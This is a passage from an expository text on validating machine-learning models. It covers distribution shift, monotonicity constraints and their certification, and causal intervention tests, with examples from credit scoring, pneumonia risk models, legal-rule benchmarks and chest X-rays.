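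Besides a run of good results, Durán and Formanek want checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They also accept agreement between models built in different ways, the history of similar simulations, and expert judgement as support, though they consider expert judgement weak by itself. A scientist who relies on any of these must be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. Some of these methods work less well for learned models. A programmer can check a simulation's code against equations taken from a theory, but a trained network has no such equations. Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence if they were all trained on the same data.

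In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) think that most people who use machine learning are already reliabilists. An expert birdwatcher can name a bird at a glance without being able to say exactly how, and deserves more trust than a novice who guesses the same name. A network trained on millions of bird photographs is in a similar position, at least for pictures like those it was trained on.

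Doctors have long used treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Critics of opaque medical software want each recommendation justified by the field's knowledge of causes and its principles for acting on them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London argues against this demand. Medicine's knowledge of causes is often incomplete, he argues, so careful testing of a system's accuracy can protect patients better than an explanation. The knee-pain algorithm supports his argument because it found what the accepted grades miss.

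### When conditions change

A process is reliable only in some range of conditions. Dragonflies find water by the way it polarises light, a method that works well wherever there is no oil. Smart and colleagues note that dragonflies also land on pools of oil, which polarise light more strongly than water does, and get stuck.

Using a model can change the conditions under which its outputs were correct. *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) retells the case of a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia better than its competitors but rated patients with asthma as low risk. This matched the hospital records, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and sent those patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death. A hospital that used the network to decide who needed intensive care would have denied those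 patients the treatment that had protected them. More testing on the old records would not have exposed the problem.

A reliabilist can answer that the network was reliable at predicting deaths under the old system of care, and that nobody had shown it to be reliable at assigning beds. That is fair, but the hospital still has to decide whether a new situation is similar enough to the old one for the track record to support trust. This is difficult, and it takes some knowledge of what the model depends on. A validator who knew that Model B used the postcode would worry about new flats in South, while one who had seen only its results would have no particular reason to. Sometimes the change does not appear in the input. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that variables a language model cannot pick up from the text can make estimates of its performance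 in new conditions too optimistic.

According to Watson's summary, the philosopher Emily Sullivan holds that models are opaque less because they are complex than because of "link uncertainty", a shortage of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. Model B is so simple that anyone can read its one non-zero weight, but the bank has no evidence apart from its old records that an address has any bearing on repayment. Goodfire's Alzheimer's network has a similar gap. On this view, inspecting a model is useful only when someone also has outside evidence to compare with the findings.

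### Proofs that a computer can check

Link uncertainty matters less when someone can fully check the answer itself. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics and wrote many of the proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

A Lean proof spells out every step, and a small program checks that each one follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules. If every step passes, the theorem is true, even if the model reached the proof by a lucky guess or muddled reasoning. A proof about all whole numbers also covers infinitely many cases, so no one has to test them one by one.

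Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended and trust the checker. That trust rests partly on the checker's record of reliability, although experts can also read its core program. The check covers one proof and gives no assurance about the model's next unchecked answer.

The bank with ten yes/no facts could do something similar by checking all 1,024 combinations if it knew the right decision for each. It does not, because repayment takes years to observe and people with the same ten answers may behave differently. Most uses of learned models resemble lending more than mathematics in this respect.

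### When checking the process adds information

A validator who receives a sealed model might think it equally likely to be Model A or Model B. Both make the same decisions on all 1,000 records, so under Bayes' rule those decisions favour neither model and the odds stay even. If the validator expects the new flats and the factory closure, the best forecast of next year's accuracy is 75.6 per cent, halfway between 81.6 and 69.6. Testing the made-up low-debt applicant from South identifies the model, and the forecast becomes either 81.6 or 69.6 per cent. If nothing will change in either postcode, the test still identifies the model, but the forecast stays at 82 per cent.

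Process validation therefore adds information about future accuracy when the processes that fit the evidence would give different answers in conditions where the model may be used, and nobody can check those answers in time. It is most valuable where failures are rare but serious, because the 3/*n* bound then requires more tests than anyone can run. It also requires enough domain theory to tell which process is sound.

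A model's process can be worth checking even when the check would not change the forecast, for example when a lender has a duty to explain a refusal. Smart and colleagues argue that reliability can justify believing an output without morally justifying what people do with it, and that high-stakes uses need robust human procedures around the model.

The check must also be reliable. If a method for identifying the process is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever model it is applied to, its verdict moves even odds to four to one, while a method that is right half the time leaves the odds unchanged. Watson complains that the vast majority of methods for explaining learned models come with no estimate of their error rates, so a validator who uses one often cannot know how far to move the odds.

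## Monotonicity constraints: guarantees built into the model

A mathematical proof avoids this difficulty because there is no error rate to estimate. If a developer proves that a lending model's risk score never falls when the debt ratio rises, this holds for every possible applicant, including people unlike anyone in the bank's records. Credit modellers commonly guarantee monotonicity in this way. The guarantee covers one part of domain theory, the direction in which a factor should move the score.

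### Definition for one input and for several

A model *f* with a single input is monotone if *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′) whenever *x* ≤ *x*′. If the output should fall as the input rises, as risk should when income rises, the developer can reverse the sign of the input and apply the same definition.

Most models also have inputs with no expected direction, such as the purpose of a loan. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits the inputs into a constrained group, *a*, and a free group, *b*. The model is monotone in the constrained group if, for every *b*, *f*(*a*, *b*) ≤ *f*(*a*′, *b*) whenever each number in *a* is no larger than the matching number in *a*′. The definition does not rank two applicants if one has more debt and the other has more missed payments.

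Plotting the output against one input at a time, as people often do to check for monotonicity, can miss violations. Suppose a model gives a risk score of 0.4 to applicants with both high debts and missed payments, 0.2 to applicants with only one of these problems, and 0.5 to applicants with neither. If a validator starts from an applicant with both problems, removing either one lowers the score to 0.2, as it should, but removing both raises it to 0.5. Liu and colleagues found a real example in a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk of reoffending. For one person in the data, the plots for all four constrained inputs showed no violation, yet lowering several of those inputs together increased the score.

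### Building the constraint into a network

A network is monotone if none of its weights is negative and its activation function never decreases. The activation function is the fixed rule that each unit applies to its weighted sum before sending on the result. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with zero. The proof takes four steps:

1. Raise one input and leave the others alone. Each unit in the first layer multiplies that input by a weight of zero or more, so its weighted sum rises or stays the same.
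2. The activation function never turns a larger sum into a smaller number, so the unit's activation also rises or stays the same.
3. The second layer therefore receives numbers that have all risen or stayed the same, and steps 1 and 2 apply to it in turn.
4. Repeating the argument layer by layer shows that the final output cannot fall.

Raising several inputs together is the same as raising them one after another, so the proof covers that too. Units also add a constant to their sums, which can be positive or negative because it doesn't change with the input.

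A tiny network makes the rule concrete. Let *d* be the debt ratio and *m* the number of missed payments in the past year:

- *h*₁ = ReLU(2*d* + *m*)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(*d* + *m* − 1)
- score = 0.6*h*₁ + 0.3*h*₂

For an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.4 and one missed payment, *h*₁ is 1.8 and *h*₂ is 0.4, so the score is 1.20. If the ratio rises to 0.5, *h*₁ becomes 2.0 and *h*₂ becomes 0.5, so the score rises to 1.35.

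If the last weight is changed from 0.3 to −1.5, the same applicant's score falls from 0.48 to 0.45 as the ratio goes from 0.4 to 0.5. For an applicant with no missed payments, the score still rises from 0.48 to 0.60 because *h*₂ stays at zero. A validator who tested only such applicants would not find the fault.

A network with a negative weight can still be monotone. If the last weight is −0.5, the score never falls, because *h*₁ always rises fast enough to make up for *h*₂. The sign rule therefore excludes some monotone networks. Liu and colleagues point out that it also forces a ReLU network to be convex, so its slope can never decrease. Such a network could not learn that the first missed payment matters more than the fifth. An S-shaped activation function removes that restriction, and the proof still holds.

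Monotonicity also makes it easy to bound the output for a whole group of people, such as everyone with a debt ratio from 0.2 to 0.4 and at most one missed payment. With the original weights, the lowest score in this group occurs at the smallest values of both inputs and the highest at the largest values, so all the scores lie between 0.24 and 1.20. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, use this property to replace a long calculation through every layer with two runs of the network.

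### Enforcing it in boosted trees

Many lenders use boosted trees instead of neural networks. A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of yes/no questions, and each end point, or leaf, has a number. A boosted model adds up the numbers from many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it.

The training program enforces the constraint each time it considers a new split. Suppose a split at a debt ratio of 0.4 would add 0.10 to the risk score of applicants below that point and 0.30 to the score of those above it. The constraint allows this split because the added risk is greater for applicants with higher debt ratios. If the two numbers were reversed, the program would reject the split and try another.

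Later questions could still undo this. If the program then split the low-debt group by employment, unemployed people in that group might get 0.35, which is more than unemployed people with high debts get. A common solution is to make the midpoint of the original two numbers, 0.20, the maximum for every later leaf on the low-debt side and the minimum for every later leaf on the high-debt side. Each tree is then monotone in the debt ratio, and so is the sum of the trees.

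In *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, Tan (2026) says that boosted trees with these constraints have become the de facto standard in credit modelling. Lenders usually feed them summaries of a customer's history, and the guarantee extends to the raw history only if each summary is itself monotone. An average or maximum balance never falls when one month's balance rises, but volatility can. For example, if a customer's balances are 0, 100 and 100, raising the first to 100 removes all the variation. Tan therefore excludes volatility, trends and the time since the last breach of a limit from scores that must carry a full guarantee.

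### Certifying a network after training

Developers can also train a network with weights of either sign and check afterwards whether it is monotone. In the small network with a last weight of −1.5, the slope of the score with respect to debt depends on whether *h*₂ is on (above zero). The slope is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 when *h*₂ is off and 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3 when it is on. The lowest slope is negative, so the network fails the check.

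A network with *n* such units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, too many to list. Liu and colleagues use a mixed integer linear programming solver, software that minimises a linear expression when some of its variables must be whole numbers. Each unit gets a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and linear inequalities tie that variable to the inputs. The solver then looks for the lowest slope that any permitted input can produce. If the bank accepted only people with no missed payments and debt ratios below 1, *h*₂ would never turn on and the faulty network would pass.

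The network is certified if the lowest slope is zero or more. The solver can often stop before finding the exact minimum, because any non-negative lower bound is enough. Even so, Liu and colleagues consider an exact answer impractical once there are around 1,000 whole-number variables. For deeper networks, they check each pair of layers separately. If every pair is monotone, the whole network is monotone, but a monotone network can fail this test because two non-monotone pairs can together form a monotone network.

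To get networks that pass, they add a training penalty for negative slopes, which they measure at 1,024 random points at each step. If the trained network fails the check, they increase the penalty and train again. They report that their networks have higher test accuracy than earlier networks that were monotone by design.

A training penalty does not by itself guarantee that a network will be monotone. *DIM* (Salim, Yu and Zhao, 2025) penalises a network when its predictions rise more slowly than a straight line fitted to them, and reports better predictions of taxi-style ride demand in Chicago. But this penalty would also apply to a curve that rises and then levels off, which is monotone. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) compared penalised and unconstrained networks on pairs of inputs that differed only by an increase in exposure, such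 as a higher balance. The score fell when exposure increased, violating monotonicity, in about 35 per cent of pairs for the penalised networks and about 40 per cent for the unconstrained ones. Some of the pairs came from a deliberate search for violations, and a heavier penalty would probably have reduced the penalised networks' rate. Networks built to be monotone had no violations in 128,724 pairs.

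In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) showed that checking a ReLU network for monotonicity is as hard in the worst case as certifying its robustness, which means proving that no input within a given range produces a forbidden output. Both problems are co-NP-complete. It is easy to confirm that two given inputs violate monotonicity, but no method can quickly rule out violations in every network unless P equals NP.

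Wurm's argument turns a logic puzzle into a network *g* whose output is above zero for some input *z* if the puzzle has a solution, and zero everywhere if it has none. A final unit computes ReLU(*g*(*z*) − *t*), where *t* is an extra input between 0 and 1. Its output falls as *t* rises whenever *g*(*z*) is above zero, so the whole network is monotone (non-decreasing) in *t* only if the puzzle has no solution. Anyone with a fast monotonicity checker could therefore solve such puzzles quickly.

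Wurm credits earlier work with the basic hardness result for checking monotonicity in ReLU networks. Wurm's proof constructs the network explicitly and shows that networks with smooth activation functions are at least as hard to check. A network trained on credit records may be much easier to check than one built to encode a puzzle, and existing robustness software can check it. Still, Wurm considers it reasonable to build monotonicity into the design, since checking it then only requires reading the signs of the weights.

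### Asthma and pneumonia

All these methods assume that someone has already chosen correctly whether each constrained input should raise or lower the prediction. The data can suggest the wrong direction, as they did for the pneumonia network that rated patients with asthma as low risk.

The network came from a mid-1990s project that aimed to reduce hospital admissions by predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why the researchers decided not to use it. On one dataset the network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

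A less accurate system that learned readable rules produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers inferred that the network must have learned the same pattern, though nobody had read it in the network itself. The intensive care these patients received is one reason for the pattern. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

The researchers knew ways to correct the network for asthma, such as removing that input, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and the network might therefore have classed them as safe to stay at home. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could fix that by changing one weight.

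Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and used a generalised additive model. This kind of model computes a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

score = constant + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(heart rate) + …

The model also includes ten terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps. Its AUC was about 0.86, compared with 0.84 for logistic regression on the same data, so in this case the model was readable without being less accurate.

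The graph for asthma showed the same drop in risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care. A doctor could flatten the asthma graph to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, without retraining the rest of the model.

Suppose the developers had instead required that asthma never lower the risk. Since the data favor a negative effect, training would most likely have set the effect to exactly zero. The model would then have treated patients with asthma like everyone else, although they are at much higher risk if they are not in hospital. To give asthma its proper weight, someone would have had to supply a number from medical knowledge or other data.

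The lower risk might also have returned through other inputs. The records listed wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a model free to raise or lower the risk for these could have used them as partial substitutes for asthma. A constraint also covers only the effects someone thought to constrain. Doctors would surely have listed asthma but might not have thought of chest pain. The graphs let them notice patterns they had not thought to look for.

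Constraints can still be useful for correcting a readable model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, enforces monotonicity to fix the pneumonia model's curve above age 100, where there were presumably few patients in the training data. Correcting how the model handles asthma would probably make it slightly less accurate on held-back hospital records, because those records contain the same pattern, so the correction would look like a loss under output validation.

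### What the constraint costs in accuracy

When the true relationship is monotone, the constraint appears to reduce predictive performance very little. Tan tested this on synthetic histories in which higher exposure always meant higher risk. Across five settings, the monotone network's AUC ranged from 0.0004 below that of the better of two unconstrained networks to 0.0023 above it. The largest loss in AUC within any comparison's 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.0017. A loss of that size would mean misordering 17 more of every 10,000 pairs made up of one person who defaults and one who does not.

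This test favoured the monotone network, because the formula that generated the risk came from the same family. It is also a clear case of underspecification, because the unconstrained networks were about as accurate yet often lowered the score when exposure rose.

Tan's other study, from October 2026, uses five real credit datasets, which are less tidy. One of them, from a competition run by the lender Home Credit, makes it possible to separate the performance lost to monotonicity from the performance lost to restricting the inputs. Tan trained boosted trees on a sample of 300,000 cases and tested them on randomly chosen cases and on cases from later weeks.

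| Inputs to the model | AUC, random cases | AUC, later weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 229 inputs, none constrained | 0.8141 | 0.8306 |
| The same 229 inputs, 147 constrained | 0.8092 | 0.8264 |
| Only the 147 constrained inputs | 0.8014 | 0.8210 |
| 13 summary scores, all constrained | 0.6459 | 0.6944 |

On random cases, constraining the 147 inputs lowered performance by 0.0049. Removing the other 82 inputs lowered it by another 0.0078, and replacing everything with 13 summaries reduced it by 0.1555. Nearly all the loss therefore came from discarding information. A bank that compared only the first and last rows might blame the drop on monotonicity, even though the constraint contributed very little to it. These figures come from one training run per model, so the two small differences are less certain than the large one.

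A strict policy also rules out useful statistics that aren't monotone. The summaries in Tan's studies make an exception for volatility. On American Express data, that exception added about 0.01 on the scale of another competition, where the unconstrained model scored 0.78 on random customers.

When Tan raised individual inputs in the same American Express data, an unconstrained model's score moved against the expected direction in 9.1 to 15.2 per cent of cases, depending on the group of customers and the set of inputs. This never happened with the constrained models.

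However, "the wrong way" here means against the direction that Tan found in the development data. Taking directions from the data is reasonable for measuring how much a constraint hurts performance, but it is a poor way to bring in domain theory. Anyone who did this with the pneumonia records would have guaranteed that asthma always lowered the predicted risk.

### Why a monotone model can still reason badly

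Model B passes a monotonicity check by ignoring debt. Monotonicity also doesn't limit how a model uses its unconstrained inputs. A hospital model could be monotone in every medical measurement and still base most of its score on which scanner took the image. Tan therefore treats monotonicity as necessary but not sufficient for approving a credit model. Lenders still have to check, among other things, that the reasons they give for refusals make sense and that the model treats regions fairly.

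The guarantee also does not protect a model's accuracy when conditions change. Tan added three learned features, all designed to be monotone, to the 13 Home Credit summaries. The features improved results on random cases. But when the competition's organisers scored the models on hidden later weeks, the features lowered the score on the final portion of the data from 0.209 to 0.044. The competition's measure penalises models whose ranking of borrowers gets worse from week to week. A second version, trained from a different random start, also did worse than the model without the features, but by about half as much.

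Sometimes a monotonicity constraint is wrong. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, risk was high for heart rates of 10 to 30 beats a minute and again from 125 to 200. If a developer required risk to rise with heart rate, the model could not rate a patient at 20 beats a minute as riskier than one at 70. The developer could instead require risk to rise with distance from the normal range, but only someone who knew about the U-shape would think to do so.

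Fingerhut and colleagues offer a more flexible design that subtracts one monotone network from another. The difference can rise and then fall. For example, min(*x*, 1) − max(*x* − 1, 0) rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then returns to 0 at *x* = 2. Running each network twice still gives bounds on the output, but they may be loose. In this example they are −1 and 1, while the true range is 0 to 1. The design no longer guarantees that the output moves in only one direction, so the model can represent a U-shaped risk but can also learn a spurious one.

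Other effects depend on context. A rise in blood pressure is good for a patient in shock but bad for one with hypertension, so no single direction is right for both. If context changes only the size of an effect, a monotone model can allow for it. Tan trained mortgage models on loans made up to 2005 and tested them on loans from 2007 to 2009, after the US housing boom had ended. In these models, unemployment and house prices determined how quickly old debts were discounted and how heavily new ones counted. The direction of these two series' effects was unconstrained, but more debt never lowered a borrower's predicted risk.

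This design raised AUC by 0.015 to 0.021 on loans from Fannie Mae, a government-backed mortgage company, and by 0.006 to 0.013 on loans from Freddie Mac, a similar company. Adding the same two series as ordinary inputs made the Fannie Mae results slightly worse, because the trees had been trained on data from a boom and extrapolated badly to the crisis. The improvement came from better modeling how the economy affects borrowers, which monotonicity alone would not have achieved.

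### Monotone language models

Monotonicity constraints need inputs with an agreed order, which ordinary text lacks. A debt ratio of 0.5 is higher than one of 0.4, but "river" and "loan" have no such order. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, and raising one of those numbers has no fixed meaning that experts could have a theory about. Adding words doesn't provide an order either. "The patient has a fever" becomes less worrying if the next sentence mentions a vaccination the day before, and a single "not" can reverse a claim.

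Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, try to define an order for some texts. For example, they treat a prompt that describes a drug as having severe side effects and requiring medical supervision as stronger than one that mentions only side effects. With enough pairs of prompts in a known order, a developer can train probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations. Each probe defines a direction inside the model along which prompts can be ordered from weaker to stronger. The quality of the order depends on the people who choose the pairs, and the order covers only the properties they choose.

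Cooper and colleagues applied this to T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters. They replaced its feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately and hold about 40 per cent of the parameters. The new layers guarantee that if one set of activations is at least as strong as another in every chosen direction when it enters a layer, it is still at least as strong when it leaves. They put no constraint on attention, the mechanism that lets each position draw on the others, so they acknowledge that the model as a whole is not guaranteed to be monotonic.

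Attention is hard to make monotonic because it divides a fixed amount of weight among positions. Suppose two positions have values of 100 and 0 and each gets half the weight, for a total of 50. If the second value rises to 1 and its weight rises to 73 per cent, the total drops to about 28, although neither value has fallen. For this reason, Tan rules out attention in credit scores that must be guaranteed monotonic.

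The constraint made T5-small harder to disrupt. In an attack that replaced up to five words or word fragments in a news article, the share of attempts that made the model's performance more than 10 per cent worse fell from 63 to 19 per cent. The constraint also lowered the model's summary scores by about 3 per cent on a standard measure of overlap with human-written summaries. The attack uses the model's gradients to choose replacements, and Cooper and colleagues think the monotone layers flatten those gradients. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a less effective attack rather than a sounder model. The experiment also tested only resistance to altered text, not whether stronger evidence led to a stronger conclusion.

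Certifying an ordinary language model after training looks no more practical. Exact certification becomes impractical at around 1,000 units, and the original T5-small has about 24,600 for every position in the text (12 feed-forward layers with 2,048 inner units each). OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had nearly 3,000 times as many parameters as T5-small. Cooper and colleagues leave larger models to future work, and as of early December 2026 there seems to be no published monotone language model bigger than theirs.

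A lender can still combine the two kinds of model. A language model reads the application and extracts the debt ratio, and a small monotone model calculates the score from that ratio. The guarantee covers only the second step. If the language model misreads the applicant's debts, the score will be wrong, so the lender needs another way to check the extraction.

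## Causal checks: changing the input and watching the answer

A lender can check that extraction by editing an application and rerunning the language model. If the lender doubles the applicant's stated monthly payments and the extracted debt ratio stays the same, the model has misread something. Tests like this only require running the model, so they work on both a formula with two weights and a frontier system.

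### Association and intervention

In the invented bank's records, Model A gives every borrower in South a higher risk score than every borrower in North, although it does not use the postcode. Its scores are associated with postcode because people in South had larger debts. An intervention removes this association by changing one factor and keeping the rest fixed. Changing only the postcode changes Model B's score but not Model A's.

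Because a model is a program, a tester can run it twice on the same applicant with one detail changed. Doctors need randomised trials to get this kind of causal evidence about a drug, because they can't both treat and not treat the same patient.

Write *f*(*x*) for the model's output on input *x*, and *x*[*j* → *v*] for the same input with factor *j* set to the value *v*. There are two basic tests:

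- **Intervention test**, for a factor that should matter: *f*(*x*[*j* → *v*′]) − *f*(*x*[*j* → *v*]) has the sign, and if possible the size, that domain theory predicts.
- **Invariance test**, for a factor that should not matter: |*f*(*x*[*k* → *v*′]) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ ε, where ε is a small tolerance.

If the model gives a decision instead of a score, the intervention test requires the correct decision on the changed case, and the invariance test requires the same decision as before. Model B fails both because it ignores debt and reacts to the postcode. A tester needs both tests because a model that refused everybody would pass every invariance test, and one that reacted to every detail would pass many intervention tests.

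### A welfare rule with six conditions

The clearest experiments use rules that the experimenters wrote down themselves, because they then know the right answer to every altered case. The fictional pensioners' benefit that Steging and colleagues used comes from Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*. It pays for visits to a husband or wife in hospital, and a claimant must meet all six conditions:

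1. The claimant is at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man.
2. The claimant has paid four of the last five yearly contributions.
3. The claimant is married to the patient.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The claimant lives within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is staying there, or beyond 50 miles if the patient is an out-patient.

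Twelve inputs describe these facts, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones. Each training set had 2,400 cases, half of them eligible. A program built each ineligible case to fail one chosen condition and filled in the other facts at random. Three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers between input and output), then got 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 per cent of new cases right.

To test how the networks handled the age condition, Bench-Capon gave them cases that met the other five conditions and varied the age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, for men and for women. The output should jump from 0 to 1 at 60 for women and 65 for men. In the first two networks, it stayed close to 1 even for very young claimants. The third network responded to age and sex, but it accepted people who were far too young, and its age thresholds for men and women were fifteen years apart instead of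 five. It was also the least accurate of the three on the ordinary test. All three networks ignored the distance condition.

A network can ignore two of the six conditions and still score 99 per cent. Suppose it has learned the other four. Of the 1,200 ineligible cases, 800 were built to fail one of those four, so the network rejects them. The remaining 400 have random values for the four conditions, and each condition fails about half the time. The first condition rules out about 200 of these, the second 100, the third 50 and the fourth 25. The network therefore wrongly accepts about 25 of the 2,400 cases.

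Bench-Capon then tested the networks on data in which every ineligible case failed exactly one condition, and their scores fell to between 72 and 77 per cent. If half of the test cases were eligible, as in the training data, a network that had fully learned four conditions would have scored about 83 per cent, so the networks had probably learned even those four imperfectly.

Retraining on cases that failed a single condition helped two of the three networks, which then scored about 98 per cent on the harder test and 99 per cent on the ordinary one. The age threshold was still fifteen years too low, at 45 for women and 50 for men, but the five-year gap between them was right. The third network never got much above 80 per cent.

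Almost thirty years later, Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern software and ran each version 50 times. They used dedicated test sets to score what Bench-Capon had shown in graphs. In the 40,000 cases of the age test, every other condition holds and each combination of age and sex appears equally often, so eligibility depends on the age rule alone. The distance test works the same way. The table gives the average percentage of cases that networks with one hidden layer answered correctly.

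| Training data | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 2,400 single-failure cases | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 50,000 single-failure cases | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

A network that approved everyone would score 50 per cent on the distance test, so the networks in the first row had learned essentially nothing about distance. Changing the mix of the original 2,400 cases helped more than using twenty times as much ordinary data. The two networks trained on 50,000 cases score almost the same on the ordinary test.

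Someone has to know the rule to build either the dedicated tests or the better training data. Bench-Capon made this point in 1993, and also asked which training set real claims would resemble. If claimants understand the rules, people who plainly do not qualify will seldom apply, so real refusals might mostly come from failing just one or two conditions, and an ordinary test would catch much of the problem.

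### Liability in Dutch law

Steging and colleagues then moved on to a real law, the Dutch civil code's rule on unlawful acts. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, by Steging, Renooij and colleagues, quotes the rule as requiring a person who commits an unlawful act to repair the damage if the act "can be imputed to him". An act is imputable if it results from the person's fault, or from a cause for which the person is answerable by law or common opinion. The rules also cover causation, damage, grounds of justification and the purpose of the violated norm. Ten yes/no facts settle every case, and 112 of their 1,024 possible combinations create a duty to repair the damage.

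Networks trained on all the combinations learned the law perfectly or almost perfectly. Steging and colleagues then trained others on 500 cases, which covered about 35 per cent of the combinations. These scored 98 to 99 per cent on the ordinary test. To test imputability, the team used the 128 combinations that meet all the other requirements. The act is imputable in 112 of these and not in the other 16. The networks scored between 91 and 94 per cent, only a few points above the 87.5 per cent that a network would score by imposing liability in every case.

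In the 16 non-imputable cases, the output of the three-layer networks averaged 0.875 when it should have been 0. Steging and colleagues conclude that the networks wrongly imposed liability in 87.5 per cent of such cases. That figure seems inconsistent with their accuracy table. An accuracy of 91.45 per cent on 128 cases means about 11 errors, so even if all of them were in non-imputable cases, the share would be about 68 per cent. An average output also differs from a share of decisions. On either figure, the networks held most of these people liable for acts the law does not attribute to them.

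The training data did little to teach the networks the imputability condition. An act can be imputable in three ways, and only one combination of answers rules out all three. Imputability alone would have decided the outcome in about four of the 500 training cases, on average. By contrast, the networks hardly ever imposed liability for a lawful act, so they had picked up the concept of unlawfulness but mostly missed imputability.

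In the group's later paper, *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij tested whether two standard explanation tools, one based on Shapley values, would have exposed the faulty welfare networks. For networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, the Shapley tool assigned little importance to sex, patient type and distance, which correctly indicated a problem. For networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, it assigned high importance to patient type and distance, although those networks scored only 64 per cent on the distance test. They were using the right inputs in the wrong way, which a test with known answers can show but a ranking of inputs cannot.

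In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij tested networks on the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Legal experts had reduced the article to 32 yes/no factors grouped into five issues, and a violation requires all five. The researchers trained the networks on 5,000 artificial cases and scored them with a correlation measure on which 100 is perfect. The networks reached 99.49 on ordinary cases but only 93.09 and 94.94 on tests of the two most complicated issues. Training on cases that failed a single issue raised those two scores to 98.34 and 99.08, and slightly improved the ordinary score. The benefit was largest when training data was scarce, as it usually is in law. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers corrupted up to about 40 per cent of the facts in the training cases.

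*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025), from the same group, tests language models on puzzles in which one witness reports that a train is late, a second calls the first a liar, a third calls the second a liar, and so on. Each witness added to the end of the chain reverses the correct answer, so the puzzles amount to a long series of intervention tests. On puzzles with up to 25 statements, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, got 54 per cent right, when answering "yes" every time would have got 52 per cent. The models tested date from January 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method remains more useful than the results, because a program can generate puzzles with new names, statements and chain lengths that no model has memorised.

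### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they came from

No one can write down the complete rule for pneumonia, so researchers working with X-rays had to find spurious cues less directly. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The images came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana.

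A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The network had used the hospital as a cue. Sorting the combined images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network could tell which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right helped identify the hospital, but so did most other parts of the image.

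A drop in performance at a new hospital does not by itself identify the cause, since patients, scanners and labelling habits all change at once. Indiana also had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its AUC could plausibly be between 0.745 and 0.885. Zech and colleagues therefore intervened on the training data. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5 per cent of patients overall, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

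| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital carried no information about pneumonia, the network did about equally well everywhere. As the hospital became more informative, the network's results improved at the hospitals it was trained on and tended to get worse in Indiana. A developer who looked only at the middle column would have picked the network with the worst result elsewhere.

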